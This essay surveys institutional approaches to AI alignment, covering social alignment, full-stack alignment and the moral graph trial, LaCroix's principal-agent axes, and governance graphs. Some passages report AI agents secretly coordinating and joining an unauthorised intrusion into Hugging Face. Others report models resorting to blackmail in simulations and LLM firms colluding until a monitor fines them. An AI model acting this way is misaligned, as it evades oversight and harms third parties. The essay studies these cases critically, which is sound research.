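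The third column is the difficult one because people disagree about how bad polarisation is. A vote may not resolve the disagreement, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a *partial ordering*, which contains only the comparisons on which people generally agree. A system is socially aligned if it never contradicts any of these comparisons. In the example, people might agree that the medium setting is better than the strong one but disagree about medium and weak. A socially aligned system could then use either the medium or the weak setting.

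This makes the standard usable, but it gives less guidance the more disputed a question is. It also depends on which group counts as society. A company's system may take customers from a rival, which benefits the company's staff and shareholders but harms the rival's. Korinek and Balwit still call the system aligned at the national level, because most countries allow competition that is lawful and benefits consumers. By the same reasoning, a military system could serve one country well but be misaligned with humanity.

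Until recently, societies relied on norms for operators and expected operators to control their machines. Korinek and Balwit point out that this works only if operators follow the norms and machines do what their operators intend. When a company pursues profit regardless of the harm, a machine that carries out its instructions more reliably does more harm. They want some norms to apply directly to AI systems, and note that it is easier to check a lending algorithm for bias than to check the separate decisions of many loan officers. The norms can also be out of date. For example, few countries needed a law against mass surveillance when watching people took so much labour that governments reserved it for important targets.

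### Governments and chatbots as "alignment systems"

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, go further and define alignment without reference to AI. They call anything that aims to bring the future into line with the will of humanity an *alignment system*. A local government, the United Nations, a company or a chatbot can each be one. Their reason is that governments and firms are the most powerful systems people have built so far, and that researchers have spent much longer studying how these can serve people who disagree than how AI can.

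Konya and colleagues follow Thomas Hobbes in taking a person's will to be the judgement that remains after deliberation and leads to action. The "will of humanity" is the collection of everyone's judgements of this kind about possible futures. They picture it as a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing that might be true of the future, such as "Humans no longer eat animals" or "Make tiramisu widely available".

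An ideal alignment system would choose the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(x | a) × φ(x, w),

where *x* is a possible future, P(x | a) is the chance that the action leads to it, and φ measures how well that future fits the will of the people, *w*. (The full version also adds up the results over all later times.) Suppose a council is thinking about a bus lane. It has an 80% chance of leading to a future that scores 5 and a 20% chance of one that scores 0, so its value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. If doing nothing would certainly lead to a score of 3, the council should build the lane.

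To make this choice, the council has to find out what people want, think of possible actions, predict and assess the results of each, and carry one out. Konya and colleagues describe how democratic governments do this through elections, legislatures, commissioned studies and executive bodies. Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings do something similar, but they learn which answers people like without the important step of predicting how those answers will affect the world.

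Companies learn what consumers want from their purchases, and usually assume that satisfying consumers makes money. Konya and colleagues are cautious about this evidence because people make some purchases without deliberating. They also say that choices made while mindlessly swiping through a feed do not express a person's will. By that standard, Mark's system may be badly aligned even with the people who use it most.

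However, the framework has a large gap. The bus lane example gave each future a single score, but residents would certainly disagree about it, and Konya and colleagues take no firm position on how to combine their views. The table would also be almost entirely empty. They calculate that if everyone on earth contributed one item and then spent a year judging one item every ten seconds, they would fill in 0.04% of it. As a rough measure of success, they suggest the share of humanity's energy use that goes towards what people want, which they estimate at about 5 terawatts out of 20. That estimate can't be much better than a guess while nearly all of the table is blank.

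People can also deliberately want bad things. A government that gave a vengeful public what it wanted would score well as an alignment system. Konya and colleagues accept that "will" includes cravings as well as ethical values. The next proposal tries to separate the two.

### How a wish for friendship becomes quarterly revenue

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), signed by more than thirty researchers including Gabriel, introduced the concept in its title. It defines full-stack alignment as the robust "co-alignment" of AI systems and institutions with what people value, which roughly means aligning both at the same time. The "stack" runs from individual users, through AI systems and the companies that deploy them, to markets and governments.

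It makes sense that they want to work on all of these together. An assistant designed to protect its user's attention is unlikely to last at a company that sells attention to advertisers, and a company that gave up the advertising money might lose its investors.

Their main example is again a recommendation system. A user joins a social network because she wants meaningful connections. The system records what she clicks and how long she stays. Managers track daily active users, advertisers track ad views, and investors track quarterly revenue. Everyone in this chain can do their job well while the user scrolls every evening and feels lonelier. *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's post for general readers, adds oversight bodies to the chain, which receive takedown requests and compliance reports that contain nothing about friendship.

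The post gives similar examples from schools, which turn a love of learning into test scores, and healthcare systems, which turn a patient's well-being into billable procedures. Edelman and colleagues add that such measures can narrow public debate. If voters and parents argue only about how to raise test scores, they may never discuss whether schools should produce creative or well-rounded citizens. Even when people notice a problem, regulation can take years, while technology changes much faster.

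The recommendation example combines two problems that need different solutions. The first is lost information, since an investor who reads a revenue figure can't tell whether users made friends or became addicted. The second is that people who have the information may have no reason to act on it. A manager might know that users are lonely and still earn her bonus from daily active users. A better measure of connection would solve the first problem, but solving the second requires changing what the manager is paid for.

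### A safety pledge under competition

A recent decision by Anthropic illustrates the second problem. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it intends to manage the risks of its models as they become more powerful. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) covered the change. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

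The condition about competitors suggests the company's reasoning. If one developer stops while equally capable rivals continue, the technology still arrives, and it may come from less careful people. The developer that stopped would also have less influence over what happens next. Both drawbacks are smaller for a company with a big lead, so a pause makes more sense.

Transformer's title suggests a harsher reading, in which companies will hold themselves back only until it becomes expensive. A pledge to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when a rival is close behind. A critic can therefore say that Anthropic removed the pledge from the situations in which it would have made a difference. The critic can add that every developer in a close race could use the same argument about its rivals, so none of them would ever pause.

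On either reading, competition changed what the company was willing to promise. This supports Edelman and colleagues' claim that market incentives can distort organisations' values, at least as far as public commitments go. It is weaker evidence about what the people at Anthropic value, because a company that cared only about safety might have made the same change if it thought its rivals were reckless, and so might a company that cared only about revenue. The attitude of people at Anthropic to a binding rule for all developers would be better evidence, since such a rule would remove the worry about falling behind.

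The case also differs from the social network in that nobody lost track of what the pledge was for or mistook a convenient number for safety. A more detailed account of what people mean by safety would probably not have saved the pledge.

### What is wrong with preferences and written principles

Edelman and colleagues nevertheless devote most of their paper to how people represent values. They think two common methods of doing so partly cause the problems in the stack.

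The first method is to model people by their preferences. Gabriel had already objected that addicts prefer things that harm them, and that behaviour alone can't show how to correct for this. Edelman and colleagues add that economists who set aside some choices, such as those made under addiction, bring in a view about what is good for people, usually without admitting it. Researchers do the same when they choose which of infinitely many pairs of options to ask about. To find out whether someone has integrity, for example, they need to know already that keeping a promise under pressure is a relevant test.

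Preferences also leave out the reasons behind them. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because harmful speech threatens people's dignity. If the groups explain themselves, each might find something to accept in the other's argument. A system given only the two rankings would treat the disagreement as a difference in taste. For the same reason, it would record a society's rejection of slavery as just another change in preferences, with no sign that it was an improvement.

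The second method is to write values down in ordinary language, as companies do in their constitutions and specifications for AI models. In one of Edelman and colleagues' examples, a student asks a system for the answers to a take-home exam. The system has been instructed to be helpful. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems, and any of these could be called helpful. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, they can't easily predict how the new words will interact with the old ones. Free text also lets in political slogans and statements too vague to use, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from a public exercise in writing principles for an AI system.

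Edelman and colleagues do not put law in this category, because it has precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to particular roles. So this criticism applies much more to a company's list of principles than to the legal alignment that Kolt and colleagues favour.

The criticism of text is less convincing than the criticism of preferences. Researchers can measure whether a modern language model applies "be helpful" inconsistently, but Edelman and colleagues mostly argue from examples. An earlier paper by some of the same people, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), concedes that a vague instruction such as "be wise" could work, because a model might fill in the details from what it already knows. It objects that nobody could then check which values the model was using, or whether they were any better than average.

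### What a thick model of value contains

The proposed replacement is a *thick model of value*. Philosophers call a word like "cruel" thick because it describes an action as well as condemning it, whereas "bad" only condemns. A thick model likewise partly specifies what a value is and how it relates to other values. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words but leaves open what people say.

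They describe four ways to build such a model, and most theories combine several of them. A designer can restrict what counts as a value. Many people want to be rich, but usually for the sake of something else, so a model might leave out wealth and keep the things people would spend it on. A designer can also require norms to be linked to real practice. A sentence in a hospital's handbook would not count as a norm unless the staff accepted it or it came from a legitimate process.

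Another test is whether a value holds up from different points of view. Honesty is useful to many kinds of people in many situations, which distinguishes it from a passing fashion. For norms, the test might be whether people could justify the rule to one another. A model can also describe how values improve. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, and use it to decide when each matters more. The new value is better by her own standards because it keeps what she cared about in both old ones.

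Edelman and colleagues hope models like this will make it harder to confuse a value with an addiction, let people express shared goals, and help AI systems apply old values to new situations. Three of the five areas of application they discuss are about AI agents.

The first area is assistants that support their users' values. If a user says he wants to be healthy, the assistant finds out whether he means a long life or the pleasure of being active before optimising his blood test results. The second is agents that understand social norms. A content moderator that bans every use of a slur will also ban members of a minority who have reclaimed it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a system could learn norms by looking for patterns in group behaviour that individual desires do not explain, then ask whether the people affected could accept a particular way of enforcing them. The third is negotiation.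 Agents that each push for their own side's preferences may turn a trade dispute into a serious conflict, but agents that can make credible commitments to shared values might find a deal. Competing AI developers would also need such commitments, if they could be verified, before they could all agree to pause.

The other two areas are about institutions. In the *economy*, Edelman and colleagues imagine intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of consumers. A gym would earn money when its members stayed fit and energetic, and an AI company when its users' lives went well. This part of the programme deals most directly with the manager's bonus, because it changes what companies are paid for. But somebody would have to measure how well people's lives were going, and companies would have a strong incentive to manipulate the measure, just as teachers have an incentive to drill pupils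 for a test. Edelman and colleagues list this as an open question.

AI could move too fast for *democratic regulation*. A company might use it to get permits for a construction project that displaces thousands of people before they have time to object. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI representatives with a model of what residents value could negotiate limits on their behalf in real time. The researchers ask how such representatives could remain legitimate when they act too fast for any human to supervise, but do not claim to have an answer.

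### The moral graph trial

Klingefjord and colleagues ran the best-developed test of a thick model, a trial with 500 people recruited online to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Participants chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion; in another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework; in the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

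A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how an AI system should respond. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to at the time. It kept only the considerations that the person valued for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, for example, wants a place that is open and where they can talk intimately, but only the second consideration reflects what they value. The result was a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Some people who at first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion ended up with a card about helping the girl find mentors with more life experience.

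To compare the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which a person moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network a *moral graph*.

To find the winning values, they used PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. It gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. Suppose three values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. If arrows are simply counted, A wins three to one. With PageRank's usual discount of 15% a step, and a starting score of 1 for each value, A gets 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 and D gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02. D wins because people thought it wiser than A, which they had thought wiser than the other three.

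The process took a median of 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a values card, and that the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The judgements about which values were wiser formed only one small loop. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not win. People who began with ideological statements were just as likely to say that their card expressed what they cared about. In the abortion case, a value from someone with relevant experience, which the researchers defined as having considered an abortion, ranked first under PageRank but slightly lower by direct votes.

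These results are encouraging for such a short exercise on divisive questions. They show that most people can describe what they care about in this format and don't resent the process. It is harder to say whether the graph contains the participants' wisdom or GPT-4's. The model conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and composed the stories, and the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to bias in the model. A second trial with stories that presented the opposite change as a gain in wisdom would show how much the stories mattered.

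Klingefjord and colleagues also found that participants were as likely to approve a value that came from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). They take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but people might approve any kindly worded card at about this rate, whatever the question. The trial was also about what a chatbot should say, so it did not test whether a company or government would act on the graph if doing so cost it money.

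Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later. *OpenAI x DFT Early Results* lists this as a plan, along with gathering values from people around the world. Edelman and colleagues still treat the trial as their main case study, and ask whether the method can work with larger and more diverse populations. Other writers have taken up the ideas without adding much evidence. For instance, Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, uses full-stack alignment as part of a framework for comparing national AI policies.

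Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. They argue that early work shows the approach is viable, citing the moral graph and game simulations in which agents learn norms from a group's behaviour, and they call for a coordinated research programme to develop it. This is a reasonable case for funding more trials, but it gives a regulator little reason to adopt the approach yet.

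### Whose idea of a good life

Many people will be more worried about who decides what counts as a real value. Edelman and colleagues reply that full-stack alignment is pluralistic. A thick model sets the form that values take and leaves their content to the people who hold them, just as a grammar sets the form of sentences and leaves what they say to the speaker. They also argue that the alternatives only look neutral, because anyone who uses preferences has to decide which ones to count.

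The second reply is stronger than the first. Nobody can design a school or a recommendation system without some view of what is good for people, and it is better to state that view openly. But the form in which a value is expressed can affect its content. Someone who says that abortion is murder may be making a moral claim that she has thought about for years. A process that treats her statement as a slogan and asks what she pays attention to when she makes choices may produce a card she likes that leaves out the claim. Her agreement that the card expresses what she cares about doesn't show that it expresses everything she wanted to say.

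The economic proposals need even more agreement about the content of values. Edelman and colleagues mention higher taxes on "human-antagonistic" activity, such as the sale of addictive products. To apply that rule to a particular game, a tax office would have to decide that the game is addictive and that a person who plays it six hours a day would be better off doing something else, even if he disagrees. A grammar of values alone isn't enough to make those judgments.

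In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in a related programme to build AI that avoids harm and also helps people flourish. They warn that this could turn into paternalism, and they want individuals and communities to choose the goals a system helps them pursue. Some users might ask for an assistant that challenges their habits, and others for one that just does what they say.

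Choice of this kind works fairly well for assistants, since a user who dislikes the idea of a good life built into one can switch to another. It is much harder to offer with a tax, a school system or a market, where one set of rules applies to everyone. People who reject the values behind those rules can't opt out, so they need some way to challenge them. Edelman and colleagues want thick models to be open to inspection and debate, which would at least show people what they were challenging.

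## The view that alignment is the work of governance

Some writers treat the ability to challenge a system as the main part of alignment. They see alignment as what people do when they decide what a system is for, check how it behaves and change it. Regulators, auditors and courts already do work of this kind. In these writers' view, institutions don't contain a finished standard that engineers could copy. The work would continue even if the institutions were aligned too, as full-stack alignment proposes, because people will keep disagreeing and systems will keep failing in ways nobody expected.

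LaCroix (2026) makes the most systematic argument for this view in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. LaCroix, a philosopher, starts from the principal-agent problem, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did. They wanted machines that could learn a community's norms, but he concludes that no design can replace continuing oversight.

### Objectives, information and principals

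As LaCroix defines it, the value alignment problem can arise whenever people delegate a task to an AI system. The principal might be a user or a company, but LaCroix also counts people whom the system merely affects. One cause of the problem is a formal objective that differs from what the principal really wants. LaCroix adds that an AI system has no values of its own to pursue instead. Another cause is an *information asymmetry*, where one side knows something relevant that the other doesn't.

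He therefore describes alignment along three axes: *objectives* (how well the system's formal objective matches the real one), *information* (how well people can understand and check the system), and *principals* (whose aims the system serves).

Suppose a company screens job applications with a program that picks people who resemble employees with good appraisals. Those people may not be the ones who would do the job best, so this is a failure on the objectives axis.

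On the information axis, LaCroix borrows three problems from economics. Before buying the program, the company can't tell how well it handles unusual careers (*adverse selection*). Once the program is running, nobody can see how it weighs each application (*moral hazard*). If a manager suspects it rejects good candidates, she can't prove this to a court, because nobody knows how those candidates would have performed (*non-verifiability*). On the principals axis, the program serves the employer, but its mistakes also harm applicants.

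Progress on one axis doesn't guarantee progress on the others. The company could find a perfect measure of good work and still be unable to check the program's choices, or it could publish every decision while the program still served only the employer. Progress on one axis can also make another harder. A better objective may need more data and a more complex model, which is harder to understand. Giving applicants a say adds aims that may conflict, which makes the objective harder to write.

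LaCroix places both the technical and the normative problem of alignment mainly on the objectives axis, and says that dividing alignment into these two problems leaves out secrecy and power. If the company chose values on applicants' behalf, they would have no way to correct it when it got something wrong, even if choosing the right values already includes being fair to them.

### Police software that learns from past patrols

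LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, in which police use software to decide where to patrol. Its stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crimes, so the software learns from past arrests, which depend heavily on where officers were already looking.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have always sent 60 of their 100 officers to the north and 40 to the south. If each officer makes one arrest a week, the north has 60 arrests and the south has 40. Software that assigns officers in proportion to arrests will send 60 of them north again, and the police will never learn from the arrest data that the districts have equal crime. If the police instead move ten more officers each month to the district with more arrests, the split becomes 70 to 30, then 80 to 20, and each month's arrests seem to justify the last move.

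This case involves all three axes. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, and the people who build the software may not know how the police produced the data. The residents suffer most from the errors and have the least power to correct them. Replacing arrests with a better measure would help, but somebody would have to notice the problem first, and the residents, who are well placed to notice it, can't change the software.

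### Why wider use makes alignment harder

LaCroix's *scaling hypothesis* is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, as people use them in more settings, and as the people they affect become more varied. A general system has to behave well in situations unlike those in its training. New settings bring different laws and norms, and a more varied public has more conflicting interests. As models grow, fewer organisations have the expertise and computing power to examine them, so the gap between what developers know and what the people affected know widens.

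He contrasts general systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Scientists could state its goal precisely, and few people had a direct stake in how it pursued that goal. A chatbot used in schools, clinics and newsrooms has neither advantage.

The hypothesis is most convincing on the principals axis, since a system with more kinds of users will face more disagreement about what it should do. It is less certain on the objectives axis. Leibo and colleagues argued that language models have absorbed much of the common sense that earlier robots lacked, which should make many instructions easier to convey. AlphaFold also differs from a chatbot in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. LaCroix himself calls the hypothesis a structural claim, not a theorem. Systems may well get better at understanding what each person wants while it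 gets harder to decide which people they should serve.

### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost

No system can fully serve principals who want incompatible things, so LaCroix replaces the question "Is the system aligned?" with "Is the system aligned enough? for whom? and, at what cost?"

Suppose a policing program reduces burglaries by 5% but doubles the number of innocent people officers stop in one district. Whether it is aligned enough depends on how many wrongful stops people are willing to accept. Shopkeepers may give a different answer from the residents whom the police keep stopping. Lost trust in the police also counts against the program, and LaCroix would add the underpaid labour and the energy used to build it.

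Even with better tests, researchers could not score alignment exactly without a precise statement of the true objective, and if they had one, they could have built the system to pursue it. LaCroix concludes that measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle when the objective is complex enough.

That conclusion goes too far. A survey of the crimes residents had suffered could show that the arrest figures were misleading, even though it would not fully measure good policing. Auditors would need partial measures like this for LaCroix's own proposals to work. But he is right that somebody has to decide which errors matter and how many are acceptable, and that a benchmark's scoring can obscure this decision.

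He proposes different institutions for each axis. Regulators, safety boards and liability law can limit the objectives companies pursue. Audits and incident reports give outsiders information. Public consultation and representation widen the group whose interests count. Even a procedure everyone accepted as fair would work mainly on the principals axis. The objective could still be a poor stand-in for the intended goal, and the system could still be opaque.

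These institutions are familiar from debates about AI policy, and LaCroix says little about how to design them. Researchers who build institutions in software have to be more specific about their design.

### Rules that software can enforce

In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues limit the value alignment problem to *online institutions*, systems where people and software agents interact under rules that the system itself enforces. They count Uber and Amazon as examples.

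In an online institution, everything that officially matters is part of the *institutional state*, a finite set of facts that the system can observe, such as who has bought which ticket. Only actions that the rules allow can change this state. Designers can therefore say which states are better according to a given value, measure how close the system comes to them, and encourage or block the actions that affect this. They don't need to know how participants reason, because the rules apply to their actions. Police in a city lack these advantages, since they can't observe every crime and people can still do what the law forbids.

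In *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues work through an imaginary service called Easyrider, which sells train tickets through travel agencies. Its passengers value flexibility, so the designers write a rule that lets them buy or return tickets until five minutes before departure. They might also install ticket machines at stations. They consider the service flexible enough if late purchases make up more than 10% of sales. The railway company wants an adequate return on its investment, but overcrowding would annoy passengers, so it aims to fill between 60% and 80% of the seats in each carriage.

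Each group combines its scores into an overall judgement. If a group is dissatisfied, the designers revisit the earlier steps and change the rules, the measures or the choice of values. This process repeats for as long as the service runs, and is a small working example of alignment as governance.

Easyrider does well on the information axis because everyone can see the same facts, but it is weaker on the other two. Late purchases could exceed 10% because the website keeps crashing in the morning, which has nothing to do with flexibility. Noriega and colleagues also assume that the owner, the engineers and the users can reach consensus, and they let the owner make the final decision. People in the towns along the line have no part in the decisions. When the groups disagree, they can compromise by relaxing their thresholds, and the service then counts as aligned although nothing about it has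 improved. Considering only online institutions makes the problem tractable partly because it leaves out the disagreements that are hardest to settle.

### Why training each agent may not be enough

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. To get information about the evaluation system, about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

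Törnberg, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, concludes that the behaviour of a group of agents depends on the rules for how they interact, and that such rules can emerge without a designer. The incident supports the claim that rules can emerge this way well. It is weaker evidence that group behaviour depends on them, because the agents that joined the intrusion were also misbehaving individually, so better training or better isolation might have prevented the intrusion.

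*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) had already given three reasons not to rely on training alone. First, a model may learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. Second, a capable model may override its safety instructions when they get in the way of a goal. In simulated workplaces, models have resorted to blackmail while acknowledging that it broke the rules. Third, agents that behave well separately may together settle into a harmful pattern, such as keeping prices high.

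Pierucci and colleagues want designers to ask what environment would make obeying the rules an agent's best option. They propose a *governance graph*, a public specification of the statuses an agent can have, such as "active" or "suspended", and what moves it from one to another. They offer it as an addition to training.

### An experiment on collusion

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tested a governance graph in a simulated Cournot market. In such a market, firms decide at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Firms make more money if they all limit production, but each is tempted to produce more while the others hold back.

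The simulation had two firms, each run by an LLM, and two products. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that LLMs in this setting tended to divide the market, with each firm specialising in the product it could make more cheaply. The LLMs could not communicate directly, and nobody had told them to collude.

The figures reported for that earlier study show why colluding is profitable. Each product's price is 100 minus half the total output, and each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, both prices settle at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm sells only the product it can make for 40, the prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800. Colluding therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round, at the customers' expense.

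Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms simply tried to make a profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion, with no penalty for breaking the ban. In the third, a program monitored their output for signs of collusion and applied the governance graph. It could issue a warning, then impose fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspend a firm from the market. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits towards smaller fines. The program never changed a firm's production plans, though a suspended firm could not produce. Both firms received a notice about their status each round.

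Penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit if

*p* × *S* ≥ gain from colluding,

where *p* is the chance that the system catches it and *S* is what it then loses. With the figures above, the lowest fine would be 35% of 1,800, or 630. Looking at one round alone, collusion would stop paying once the chance of a fine reached 356/630, or about 56%. For the 75% fine, a 26% chance would be enough.

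The researchers measured *concentration*, the extent to which one firm dominates a product, and *specialisation*, how unevenly each firm divides its output between the two products. They compared both with the levels expected under competition and graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). Each condition had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

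| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (higher firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The written ban made little difference overall. It lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but with GPT-5 Mini the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In the copyright test by Hui and colleagues, a simple reminder had at least halved the error rate. But the agents in that test gave up almost nothing by following the reminder, whereas these firms had to give up profit, the goal they had been told to pursue.

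The governance graph lowered the average tier in all six pairings. If it had no effect, the chance of all six averages moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. To achieve this, the program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. So in most runs the threat of penalties was not enough by itself, and the program had to respond to signs of collusion as they appeared.

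The researchers graded the results on concentration and specialisation, the same two features the program penalised. But firms could also collude by each making half as much of both products, which would raise prices without raising either measure. The program had other signals that might have caught this, but the tiers would have missed it. Total profits were 79,829 without governance and 66,815 with it, but fines account for some of the difference, so the lower profits don't show that customers paid less. The experiment is good evidence that enforced rules can stop one kind of collusion between these models, and weaker evidence that they stop collusion in general.

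### Seven principles for institutions of AI agents

Törnberg wants many more experiments like this. The effect of a rule is hard to isolate in human societies because countries with different rules also have different people and histories. With AI agents, researchers can run matched populations under different rules and compare the results.

He proposes seven principles to test, taken from research on how people cooperate, produce knowledge and run organisations. One major source is Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. His example is scientific publishing by AI agents, which can write papers much faster than anyone can check them.

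| Principle | Problem | Possible rule for a journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contribution | Agents submit papers but leave the reviewing to others | Operators earn credits for reviews and spend them on submissions |
| Accountable authority | Editors may be biased or favour one operator | Editors need a good record, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Journals turn away sound but unexciting results | Reviewers judge soundness separately from importance |
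| Independent perspectives | Agents built on the same model share its errors | Reviewers use different models and record their views independently |
| Criticism and correction | Mistakes spread as agents build on earlier papers | The journal rewards replications and links corrections to later work |
| Human direction | A capable group may pursue aims that people did not choose | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
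| Learning and adaptation | Rules have effects that nobody intended | Researchers compare rules and revise them |

These principles are starting points, since arrangements that work for people may fail for software. A human reviewer can lose her reputation, but an operator can copy or replace an agent. Törnberg therefore wants accountability to rest with identifiable people or organisations. He also expects the rules to cause problems. Review credits may encourage superficial reviews, and editors who gain power through their record may become hard to remove.

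MoltJournal, a journal that Törnberg designed and runs, already applies five of the principles. He presents it as an illustration of how such rules could work, but it is not yet evidence that they do.

### Institutions inside a single system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies the same approach to the parts of one AI system. Chai compares two cities. One has no property rights or traffic laws, so police have to supervise every encounter. The other has rules that make cooperation more advantageous than conflict, so police deal only with exceptions. In Chai's view, training on human feedback resembles policing the first city, because someone has to judge the system's outputs and correct them.

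To build something more like the second city, Chai would divide a system into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. Suppose the exploration module produces a false but plausible answer. The knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, and the rules module detects an inconsistency. Both penalize the modules responsible, which then receive fewer resources. After enough rounds, making things up should lead to a greater loss of resources than working out the answer.

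People would still intervene at three levels. They would choose the modules, much as a constitution sets up branches of government. They would set how strongly each module initially influences the others, as legislators set rules. And they would monitor the balance between modules, as a regulator watches a market, and step in if, for example, the rules module's share of resources fell almost to zero.

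Chai mostly argues by analogy, and the example depends on the knowledge module having the right facts. If the module has no facts on the subject, or has stored a mistake, the false answer brings no penalty. Chai also admits that the modules could settle into a stable but useless pattern, such as giving bland answers that never cause a conflict.

### What a procedure can't decide

The main objection to all of these proposals is that a procedure can't determine which outcomes are good. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could grade collusion only because they had already chosen competition as the benchmark. They note that the same graph could govern other problems if designers changed what it detects. But a cartel could also change it to fine any firm that competed, and the warnings, fines and credits would work just as well.

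Several of these writers accept the point. Chai says that institutional design does not settle which ethical constraints to build in. Törnberg says that experiments can test whether agents follow their objectives, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. LaCroix's question has the same gap, since nobody can say whether a system is aligned *enough* without some idea of what would be better or worse.

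The best reply is that people can start without a complete standard. Chai's advice is to "design for correctability, not for correctness". People can see a correctable system's condition, detect signs of its problems, and change its behaviour by adjusting it. LaCroix likewise wants systems that people can contest and realign as their understanding of their own values changes. The residents in the policing example could recognise that the patrols were unfair without agreeing on a theory of justice, and serious consideration of their complaints would give the designers knowledge they lacked.

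This reply reduces the need for a prior standard but doesn't remove it. People who correct a system must be able to tell an improvement from other changes. They can do this with a partial standard, such as the comparisons on which Korinek and Balwit thought people generally agree, and revise it as they learn more. They also need to decide whose complaints count. A cartel with an excellent procedure for hearing only its members' complaints would get better at overcharging its customers. Anyone who wants the customers to be heard too has already taken a position on what the procedure is for.

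## What counts as an institution's values

The claim that hospitals exist for health, or courts for justice, can mean several things. It might be about what the founders wanted, what keeps the institution going, what its rules tend to bring about, or what it ought to achieve. For example, nuns might found a hospital to save souls, but it might survive for centuries because it trains good surgeons.

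An engineer who wants an AI system to fit an institution has to know which of these to aim for. A critic who thinks the institution has drifted from its purpose, or a regulator who wants to bring it back, has the same problem.

### Collective goods

Seumas Miller, who wanted robots to serve the goods that define an institution, gives the most direct account of what an institution's values are. In his theory, institutions exist to provide *collective goods* through joint activity.

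The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theory in terms of *collective ends*. A collective end is one that each participant has but nobody can achieve alone. Two people who dance together have a collective end, and so do scientists who work together on a cure for cancer. Because these ends belong to individuals, Miller doesn't need to suppose that a group has a mind of its own.

Large organisations build joint actions out of smaller ones. In a police investigation, a victim describes the attacker to an officer, two detectives interview a suspect, and forensic scientists compare DNA samples. Each of these actions has its own end, and together they serve the further end of finding out who committed the crime.

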